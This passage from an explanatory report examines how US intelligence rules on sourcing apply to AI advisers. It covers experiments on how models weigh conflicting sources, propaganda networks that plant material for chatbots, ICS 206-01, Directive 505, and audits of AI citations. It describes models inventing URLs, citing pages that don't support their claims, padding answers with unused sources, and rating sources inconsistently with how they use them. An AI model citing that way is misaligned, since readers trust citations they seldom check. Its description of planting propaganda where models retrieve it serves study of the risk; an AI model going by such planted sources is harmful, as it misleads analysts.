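Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models pay more attention to the records. Repeating the relevant facts in plain prose just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured list made no clear further difference. Adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence brought both models to about 65 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below 1 point with all of these changes.

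This suggests that an agency needs to tell the system how to use a grade in its context, and check that the instruction works on the particular model. However, the scenarios were artificial, and the researchers tried these remedies only on Qwen models. They also gave the models track records, which resemble the letter in an Admiralty Code grade but not the number, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a full grade such as "C3".

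*ConflictScore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, describes a smaller experiment in which a model judged how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before it rewrote its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. This was a preliminary test of one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose score was already fairly high.

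The type of source also affects a model's answers, even when the model has no information about that source's record. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The models favoured answers attributed to government agencies most, followed by newspapers, and then by private individuals and social media users.

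That order is a reasonable default, but it was easy to reverse. When the researchers pasted in the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched to favouring it over the government's. Showing a table from each of two different users had a similar effect. But when both users' names stood above a single table, the models mostly stayed with the government. So the models were responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training on one small model, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

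Repetition mattered much less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B by only 2 points. Newer models may be less swayed by repetition. The setups also differed. Schuster and colleagues made their models pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning, which probably makes models more likely to rely on repetition.

They also found another problem for any plan to have models grade sources. When they asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the reply went significantly against the models' own behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An agency that collected such ratings could get grades that don't match how the same model treats those sources in its answers.

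### Planted sources

Some web publishers, unlike the sources in these experiments, have reason to mislead a machine. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites run from Moscow. The network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard argued that the network's operators were trying to "groom" language models by putting falsehoods where developers would collect training text and chatbots would search. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the network's false claims, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest.

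Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, complaining that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 questions, asking each several times from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site also cautioned the reader about the claim, but only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

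They blamed data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all of the Pravda citations came in reply to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories on topics the mainstream press had not covered. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only Pravda stories.

Two studies from 2026 show how much the rate at which models repeat claims from pro-Russian sources depends on the questions. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the European Union. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI)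 deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The rate for false claims alone could be lower.

These figures fit the data-void explanation well, because the rate was highest where the researchers had looked for voids, but none of them is the overall rate at which chatbots repeat propaganda. Deliberate planting can still do harm. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially, and a propagandist who invents a story about an obscure laboratory has done so, since nobody else will have written about it. They also point out that ordinary users will seldom ask questions that fall into voids. Intelligence analysts ask them routinely, because questions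 with good public answers don't usually need an intelligence analyst. The 70% figure is therefore probably a better guide to the risk analysts face than the 5% figure.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collecting and analysing public information but much less on verifying it. Researchers had tested the more autonomous systems, which choose their own tools and searches, only when nobody was trying to deceive the systems.

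The experiments on source preferences suggest how someone might deceive a model. The government agencies in Schuster and colleagues' experiments were invented, so the models had no track record to judge and were responding to official-sounding names. Anyone can give a website such a name, and someone with 150 domains can publish the same story on all of them. Demos warned of a related tactic, in which propagandists place false material on trustworthy-looking sites so that a chatbot's search will pick it up.

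GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites that belong to known malicious state actors. In effect, this gives every page on those sites an E and discards it before it reaches the model. The list should work against the Pravda network's known domains, but it would miss new sites and hinder an analyst who studies Russian propaganda. Leaving the page in the context with its E attached would suit that analyst better, but it would be safe only if the model's answers respond to the grade. Several of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested could identify the weaker source almost perfectly and still give the same answer.

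## What do intelligence agencies now require when AI takes part in the analysis?

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Press accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement, while Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) said only that AI had generated it. Someone may still have chosen the source material or approved the text.

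Unless an officer compared the text with the underlying reports before the agency sent it out, readers had only whatever citations the system produced, and nobody could vouch for them.

### AI coworkers

Ellis also described the AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans to build into its analysts' software. According to Semafor, the agency plans to do this within two years. The tools will sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit drafts and compare them with tradecraft standards. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Within a decade, Ellis expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

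He promised that a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but most of the thinking in a report is reaching its key judgments, or main conclusions. An analyst who works out a conclusion from the source reports can usually say which ones mattered, while one who is given a conclusion and agrees with it has to guess or ask the system.

Sorting affects the analysis earlier and leaves less evidence. Suppose a coworker picks 20 reports out of 2,000 for an analyst to read. The analyst may cite those 20 perfectly and never learn that one of the other 1,980 contradicts them. Directive 206 requires citing the sources that the analysis depends on, so the endnotes wouldn't show the omission.

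Comparing drafts with the standards is the most modest of these jobs and may be the most useful. Software can easily catch a missing endnote or a sentence that combines a confidence level with a likelihood. But like ODNI's graders, it couldn't tell from a finished report how much a judgment depended on each source. An AI coworker that had helped draft the judgment would also be checking its own work.

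The agencies have other AI tools for working with sources. The CIA's Osiris summarises open-source material (information that is public or on sale) and answers analysts' questions about it. IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, set up the REASON programme to develop software that suggests further evidence to analysts. These suggestions could expose a gap in an argument, but they could also make it very easy to add endnotes supporting a judgment the analyst has already made. Readers couldn't tell the added sources from the ones that led to the judgment.

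Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several AI companies so that no single one can constrain it. That makes sense for an agency worried about its suppliers, but it makes the choice of model part of the sourcing problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that models differ widely in how far they follow the source with the better record. A reader who sees only the underlying reports would miss how the choice of model influenced the answer.

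### Standard 206-01

Congress raised the question of how to source AI before ODNI published any rules on it. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, a bill listed in ETO AGORA (a database of AI laws and policies), would have required the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress whether Directives 203 and 206 gave analysts enough guidance on using AI tools, providing sourcing information about them, and being open with customers about their use. A Director who thought the directives needed no update would have had to explain why. The bill lapsed, but Congress put a similar requirement into the defence act it passed in December 2023, summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*.

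ODNI signed its first public rules on citing AI a year later, on 2 December 2024. They are part of Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which applies Directive 206 to public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. According to Pangea Research, that version did not mention AI. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence across the agencies, called the standard "the first of several updates" and said that Congress was asking about the subject.

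The amount of sourcing depends on the product. As Pangea Research explains, a finished assessment needs citations with notes on the quality of each source. A digest of press reports needs only to identify where each item came from, and an internal research database needs good records but no formal citations.

The standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts must cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Pangea Research illustrates the details that matter for several kinds of tool:

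| Tool | Details for the reader |
|---|---|
| Generative AI that summarises reports | Model version, prompt and any standing instructions |
| Computer vision that finds objects in images | Training data, accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst set |
| Facial recognition | System, accuracy rate, confidence score and the database it searched |
| Commercial screening service | Platform, version and filter settings |

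A checklist in Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's blog post, also includes precision and recall, two common measures of accuracy. Suppose a vision system marks 40 objects in a set of satellite images as missile launchers, and 36 of them are. Its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%. If the images contain 60 launchers, its recall is 36 out of 60, or 60%. A reader who knew both figures would trust most of the system's sightings but wouldn't take an unmarked image as proof that the launchers had gone.

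These measures suit a system that repeats one narrow task much better than they suit an AI adviser, because an adviser's accuracy varies with the question and many questions have no agreed answer to score against. An adviser might be excellent at summarising trade statistics but poor at spotting a fabricated informant, and a single accuracy rate would not show the difference.

Pangea Research compares the details in an AI citation to those in a descriptor of a human source. It matches a model's training data to an informant's access, the model's accuracy rate to the informant's reliability, and its known failures to the informant's limitations. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because many AI advisers draw mainly on documents they retrieve when someone asks a question, and a description of their training data doesn't cover those documents.

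A sample citation from Babel Street, a company that sells intelligence software, names an invented AI platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing and adds, "Include citations from National Geographic." A reader can see what the analyst requested, but not which articles the platform used or whether it opened any.

### Citing an AI adviser in the missile report

Suppose the analysts in the missile example had given their sources to an AI adviser and adopted its estimate of 70%. Their endnote for the adviser might look like this:

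> **4.** AI adviser, version 3.2, used on 6 May. *Prompt:* "Using the attached reports, estimate the chance of a missile test within 30 days." *Descriptor:* The developer trained the model on public text up to last year. In our tests on past questions, its estimates were about as accurate as a junior analyst's. It sometimes treats repeated reports as independent.

This is a good endnote, and it might prompt a careful reader to ask about the newspaper story, which only repeats the informant's claim. But the reader still can't tell whether the adviser reached 70% because of the informant, the satellite image, or a mistaken belief that the newspaper had confirmed the informant's account.

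The descriptor for the human informant was better than the adviser's endnote because it described his general record and also explained that he had heard this particular claim from a colleague. The endnote covers only the adviser's general record. Neither Pangea Research's explanation of the standard nor Zubic's checklist mentions a duty to record which documents influenced a particular AI answer.

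The standard's rules on data providers come closer to such a duty. Many companies resell data from elsewhere, sometimes after adding their own analysis. When a provider isn't the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. Pangea Research gives the example of a background-check service that combines court records, credit data and public filings. If an investigator cites only the service, a reader can't judge whether the records are current or cover the right places.

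Pangea Research presents the two sets of rules separately and doesn't apply the provider rules to AI answers. One could argue that they should apply, since an AI adviser also takes documents from elsewhere and hands over an altered version. The analyst would then have to name the documents behind the answer. The analyst could copy the list of documents the adviser retrieved, but that list would not include anything that came from the model's prior knowledge.

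Single facts are simpler to source, because Directive 206 tells analysts to cite the most original usable source. If an adviser finds the depth of a harbour on the port authority's page, the analyst can open the page, check the figure and cite it directly. This doesn't work for a judgment such as the 70% estimate for the missile test. No page contains that estimate, so the analyst can cite only the adviser or the documents used to produce the estimate.

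The standard repeats Directive 206's rule that agencies must keep a record of changeable sources. An AI answer seems to qualify, since the same question may get a different answer the next day. A saved prompt and answer would let a reviewer see what the analyst saw. To let the reviewer run the question again, the agency would also need to have kept the retrieved documents and access to the same version of the model.

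It is less clear how the standard applies to an AI adviser that searches an agency's secret files. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard covers analysis drawn from all kinds of sources, as well as open-source reporting. But its subject is public and commercial information, so it does not clearly cover a system that reads informants' reports.

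### Directive 505

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed a broader directive within weeks, on 17 January 2025. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, whether the data are secret or public.

One clause of the directive links AI directly to the sourcing rules. It requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow analytic standards, including Directives 203 and 206. If an AI system gave conclusions without references, analysts would find it very hard to write proper endnotes, so an agency could hardly use the system for finished analysis and still comply. But analysts remain responsible for meeting the standards. The AI system only has to make this possible, and the directive doesn't explain how to test whether it does.

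Another clause requires agencies to maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs, "to the maximum extent practicable". This is the closest these rules come to requiring agencies to record the sources behind an answer, but an agency could reasonably read it as a requirement to keep logs. If an adviser retrieves 30 documents and writes one paragraph, a complete log would link all 30 to the paragraph, even if only two affected what it wrote. An auditor could use the log to see where to look, but not to determine which documents the paragraph depended on.

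The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons. The directive doesn't define substantial influence, so it is unclear which uses of AI require a notice. An AI system that chose the 20 reports an analyst read may have influenced the conclusion more than one that rewrote the final draft, but the rewriting is much easier to notice.

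Staff remain responsible for any analysis they base on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. The rule is sensible, but analysts will struggle to challenge a recommendation for good reasons if they can't see what it is based on. In the missile example, the analyst could compare the 70% with their own estimate, but it would be more useful to know that the adviser had counted the informant twice.

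Agencies must also periodically audit their AI systems for performance and compliance with relevant guidance. An auditor could reasonably include the sourcing rules, since the directive names them elsewhere. Each agency audits the systems it uses and need only let its own staff check the results. A central registry will hold information about each model, which should help an auditor identify the version that produced an old answer.

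Another part of the directive gives agencies a practical reason, beyond the quality of analysis, to want to know what an answer depended on. If an AI system could reveal classified material it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of anything in that material. For example, a harmless paragraph about harbour depths could be marked top secret because the system had once processed a top secret report. Staff can apply a different marking where existing guidance allows it, and they would have a better basis for doing so if they could show that the paragraph didn't depend on the report.

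Most of the directive, including its rules on traceability and notices to recipients, doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. If an analyst puts an unclassified question to a free chatbot and a judgment in a covered product depends on the answer, Directive 206 would still require a citation, but the agency may have no log to check the citation against.

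### What Congress has required

The law behind Directive 505 focuses on the models and the people who manage them. Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gave the Director of National Intelligence until 22 December 2024 to set policies on how agencies evaluate and audit their models. The policies must specify what documents an auditor should receive and when agencies should test a model for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Agencies must also track what else is affected when they retrain or retire a model. That could help with sourcing, because an agency would at least know that it could no longer reproduce certain answers.

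Some other guidance has little to do with sources. For example, interim guidance proposed in October 2024 covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most AI advisers. The summary in ETO AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) describes rules on acquiring models lawfully, protecting information about Americans and regularly reviewing the effects on privacy.

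In December 2025, Congress added a requirement that each agency have a chief AI officer and track how well its AI performs, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). A neighbouring section forbids intelligence officers to direct a vendor to alter a model so that it favours particular viewpoints, according to ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*. This rules out one way of slanting answers that a list of sources would not reveal. But the ban applies to officers, and a vendor might still build in a slant without being asked.

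The amended section 3334m, as copied on congress.wiki, also calls for testing standards that cover qualities such as performance, transparency and trustworthiness. It gives machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples of common uses. Testers can compare the output of all three with a known right answer, but they can't do that with an estimate of whether a government will test a missile next month, at least until the month is over. The section doesn't require anyone to test whether an AI system reports its sources correctly.

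The requirements may change again. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), proposed in May 2026, contains sections on analytic standards, improving the agencies' AI policies and labelling AI output used for targeting. The bill would also abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Under Directive 505, that officer sets the minimum standards for documenting AI training data, so someone else would have to take over that job.

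Directives 203 and 206 have hardly changed in the meantime. In mid-2026, the FAS list still dated both to January 2015, although ODNI has made technical amendments to Directive 203, such as one on annual training. ODNI's official list carried a notice that all the agencies' policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". So analysts who use AI work under a standard on how to cite it, a directive on how to manage it, and two older directives that don't mention it.

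### Proposals for reform

Some reformers want Directive 203 to address AI explicitly. Gerald McMahon proposed an amendment in a 2024 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He also asked whether an argument would still hold without its key information, a question that the current directives apply only to assumptions.

Others worry that the standards already hinder analysts. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, praised the adoption of common standards after the failure on Iraq but argued that they were designed for a time when information was scarce and secret. It warned that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". This goes further than van Gelder's worry that graders might just tick boxes, because it suggests that even careful compliance can waste an analyst's time.

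A former analyst, also writing in The Cipher Brief, wants to replace Directive 203's likelihood scale with a simpler one of four categories. The author thinks analysts would use it more often and more accurately, but had not shown the draft to any current or former analysts. A simpler scale might well be easier to use, but it would also make the loss of a source harder to see, because the present seven categories already hide some large changes in likelihood and four categories covering the same range would be wider on average.

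The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued for adopting AI faster, saying of new technology that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He wasn't proposing to drop the sourcing rules. But an agency that produces reports faster will have to add reviewers or review each report less, unless it also speeds up the checking.

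Directive 206 already lets analysts finish the sourcing later in a crisis, and AI can format endnotes and draft source descriptors in seconds, so there is less reason to relax the citation rules to save time. Opening the sources to check that they support the text still takes longer, and an agency in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

AI therefore strengthens the case of critics who fear empty compliance. An AI system can attach a well-formed endnote to every sentence, whether or not the sentence depended on the source. When analysts had to write each note themselves, a thorough set was at least some evidence that a person had handled the documents. That evidence is now weaker, which makes McMahon's question more useful, because answering it requires someone to set the source aside and check whether the judgment still stands.

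## Do the sources an AI system cites support what it says, and do readers check?

Anyone can open a cited page and check whether it supports an AI adviser's claim, and researchers have done this for thousands of citations. They split an answer into separate claims, fetch each cited page and check whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

Two numbers usually summarise the result. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they follow. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations.

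Suppose an AI adviser answers the earlier question about the port like this, with letters for the pages it cites:

> The main channel is 18 metres deep (A). The port authority finished dredging it in March (A, B). The port handled 40 oil tankers last year (C). It has two oil berths. It can take the largest tankers fully loaded.

Page A, from the port authority, gives the depth but doesn't mention dredging. Page B, a news story, reports that the dredging ended in March. Page C counts 40 ships of all kinds.

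The answer contains four citations, because A appears twice. Two of them support their claims (A for the depth and B for the dredging), so precision is 2/4, or 50%. The answer makes five claims, and only the depth and the dredging have full support, so recall is 2/5, or 40%.

An adviser can easily raise either number at the expense of the other. If it cited only page A, for the depth, it would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. If it cited six pages after every sentence, it might have high recall, but most of its citations would be useless.

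The scores also depend on the marking rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes the instructions for its automatic marker. A factual claim that needs a citation and lacks one gets zero for recall. The precision rule is more lenient because a citation passes if the source supports some key points of the claim. Page C might well pass, since it gives the number 40 for last year, and precision would then rise to 75%.

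Under the same instructions, a sentence needs no citation if it only summarises claims the answer has already cited. A marker could therefore excuse the last sentence about the port, although it is the one the analyst cares about. That sentence is also wrong, because the largest tankers need more than 20 metres of water when fully loaded. Precision and recall count every claim equally, so an answer can score highly even if its main judgment is baseless.

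### How often do citations hold up?

In the broadest recent audit, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. Each model could search the web and had to write a report with citations. A program then extracted the citations and fetched the pages. It checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. A claim failed the last test if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left the judge uncertain. Here are the results for seven of the models:

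| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is close to citation precision. A reader who clicks on one of GPT-5.4's links will almost certainly reach a live page on the right subject, but the page will confirm the claim only about half the time, so glancing at it is a poor check.

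Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates may not describe the best systems of late 2026.

The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the program treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was for the final sentence only, the model would lose marks for the others.

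Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. With 2 tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150, they supported 17% and 58%, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with more material to combine is more likely to cite the wrong page for a fact.

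This is awkward for intelligence work, where a thorough search is normally valued. It is another reason to prefer enough sourcing over exhaustive lists, as Directive 206 does. An agency might get more dependable citations by having the adviser answer several narrow questions, using a few documents for each, although the audit didn't test that.

The audit covered only the open web, so it doesn't show how well an AI adviser cites an agency's own files. Evidence from work that resembles intelligence analysis is scarce. Among the 74 studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made things up. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

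Human markers have also found frequent problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

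These percentages describe whole answers, so they can't be compared with the percentages of claims in the table. The questions also began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. That may have hurt Gemini most, because it often attributed information to the broadcaster but linked to another outlet or to nothing. Journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable attributions of this kind in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

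In the BBC's own share of the work, the proportion of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3% in the first study, so more of their responses could mislead readers about sources.

### Four ways a citation can fail

An AI system may cite a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems to count such cases. When an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They treated the page as real but dead if the archive had a copy, and counted the address as invented if it didn't. This method could occasionally count a real page as invented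 because the archive had missed it.

By this test, the systems had invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. Google's deep-research tool, which searches repeatedly and writes long reports, had the highest rate, at 13.3%. OpenAI's equivalent had invented 3.5%, although 10.1% of its addresses were either dead or invented. So a long search doesn't necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

Invented addresses are also the easiest failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

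Without such checks, invented references spread into work that people rely on. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for research groups, cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 invented citations in preprints and journal articles from 2025.

A citation to a real page that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch than a broken link, and it was far more common in Onweller and colleagues' audit. In a typical case from the EBU study, Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited report contained no such description.

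In a stranger case, Perplexity treated a source's lack of coverage as a denial. A Georgian broadcaster asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity answered that the broadcaster's site had nothing on the subject and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An analyst would make the same mistake by reporting that an informant had denied something he was never asked about.

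An AI system can also cite a secondary source where a primary one exists. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, and 58% were Wikipedia. In an answer for Radio France, Gemini credited a claim to a Wikipedia page but did not link to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled newspaper article, so even a reader who found the page might not be able to see the evidence.

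Precision and recall don't detect this failure, because a Wikipedia article that repeats a claim does support it. Directive 206's rule on original sources would still count against the citation. An answer could score 100% on both measures while citing three retellings of a single report, and a reader could mistake this circular reporting for independent confirmation.

Finally, a claim may have no citation. In the EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers gave no link to any specific page. A missing citation is less obvious when the rest of the answer has links. In an answer for the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Perplexity named five supposed children of Vladimir Putin without giving a source. CBC's reviewer worried that readers would attribute the names to CBC, because the answer cited CBC elsewhere.

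Some answers also listed sources they didn't use. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, called such additions "ceremonial citations". The unused pages didn't even provide background, and Directive 206 forbids analysts to list background sources merely to show how much they have read.

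*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should link every key claim to specific evidence, and that a log of what an AI agent did is no substitute. This argument is also a reason not to rely on logs alone to meet Directive 505.

### Can software judge support?

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so most large audits use a language model as the judge. The model receives the claim, the text of the cited page, and instructions on what counts as support. It returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.

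The evidence on how often these judges agree with people is limited. Onweller and colleagues cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test in which a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task scored 80% on macro-F1, a measure that averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported claims. They reviewed 50 to 100 of their own judge's verdicts by hand to align it with human judgment, but they don't report a rate of agreement.

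Errors of that size would distort an audit in a predictable way. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. If 95% of a model's citations are really sound, the judge will pass 80% of those and wrongly pass 20% of the bad ones:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

The model would score 77%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5. But if only 46% of its citations were sound, the same judge would pass 48%, which is GPT-5.4's score. An unreliable judge pulls scores towards the middle, so it can make an excellent model look mediocre while barely changing a mediocre model's score. Current judges are probably much better than GPT-3.5, which would reduce the distortion. But a judge may also give higher scores to text from its own model family, which could change the ranking.

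Human ratings are also imperfect. The broadcasters in the EBU study used the same core questions, but the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% across them. The assistants may really have performed worse in some languages, but the EBU thought differences in how journalists applied the scale probably contributed too.

Simpler software looks for the claim's figures in the cited document. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers by AI research agents, found that a number's presence in a source is weak evidence that it came from there. The "18" in the port answer, for instance, could match a page that mentions 18 berths. The study also found that most of the numbers a cautious checker couldn't verify were traceable, so a failed check is a reason to look at the source but not enough to reject the claim.

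### Do citations make readers trust an answer?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust with 303 people from an online recruitment service. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the web addresses with ones from other people's questions.

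Readers trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Readers trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The chatbot had not used even the relevant pages to write its answers, because the researchers' software found them by searching the web after the chatbot had replied.

In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results on nine topics to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In separate analyses of each topic, the effect was statistically significant for three of the nine. It was also weaker among people with a college degree, so it may be somewhat weaker among analysts.

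Li and Aral also found that highlighting passages according to the AI's confidence in them lowered trust, even when the highlighting marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants its users' trust therefore has a commercial reason to show plenty of links and few doubts, whereas the American rules call for analysts to show both.

### How often do readers open the sources?

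In everyday searching, readers almost never check the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source it cited in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Many of these searches were presumably too trivial to be worth checking.

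People checked sources more often, but still rarely, when they had a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, and even then only about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction with most of the systems was above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give a precise rate, but they mostly didn't open the sources, even though that was an obvious way to do the task.

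Click counts understate how much people check, because people also look elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help. The most common number of chatbot links opened was zero, but 82 people consulted outside sources for all six questions and 63 never did. Respondents quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described running their own web searches, and one described opening the links when the task was consequential. A separate search can show that a claim is true without showing that the cited source supports it. An analyst who then copies the AI system's citation into an endnote could still be citing the wrong page.

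Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment tended to trust an answer less when they checked its citations, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. Answers with random citations that participants checked had an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The benefit of a random citation therefore seems to disappear when a reader checks it. But participants chose when to check, and may have done so because they already doubted the answer.

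Citations may still do some good. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Li and Aral found that references led people to click more and spend longer on the results. The kind of help also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI-written explanation recommending a verdict accepted more answers and missed more errors than those who had only the document. A tool that offered supporting information without a verdict made people more cautious, sometimes too cautious.

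### Would professionals check more?

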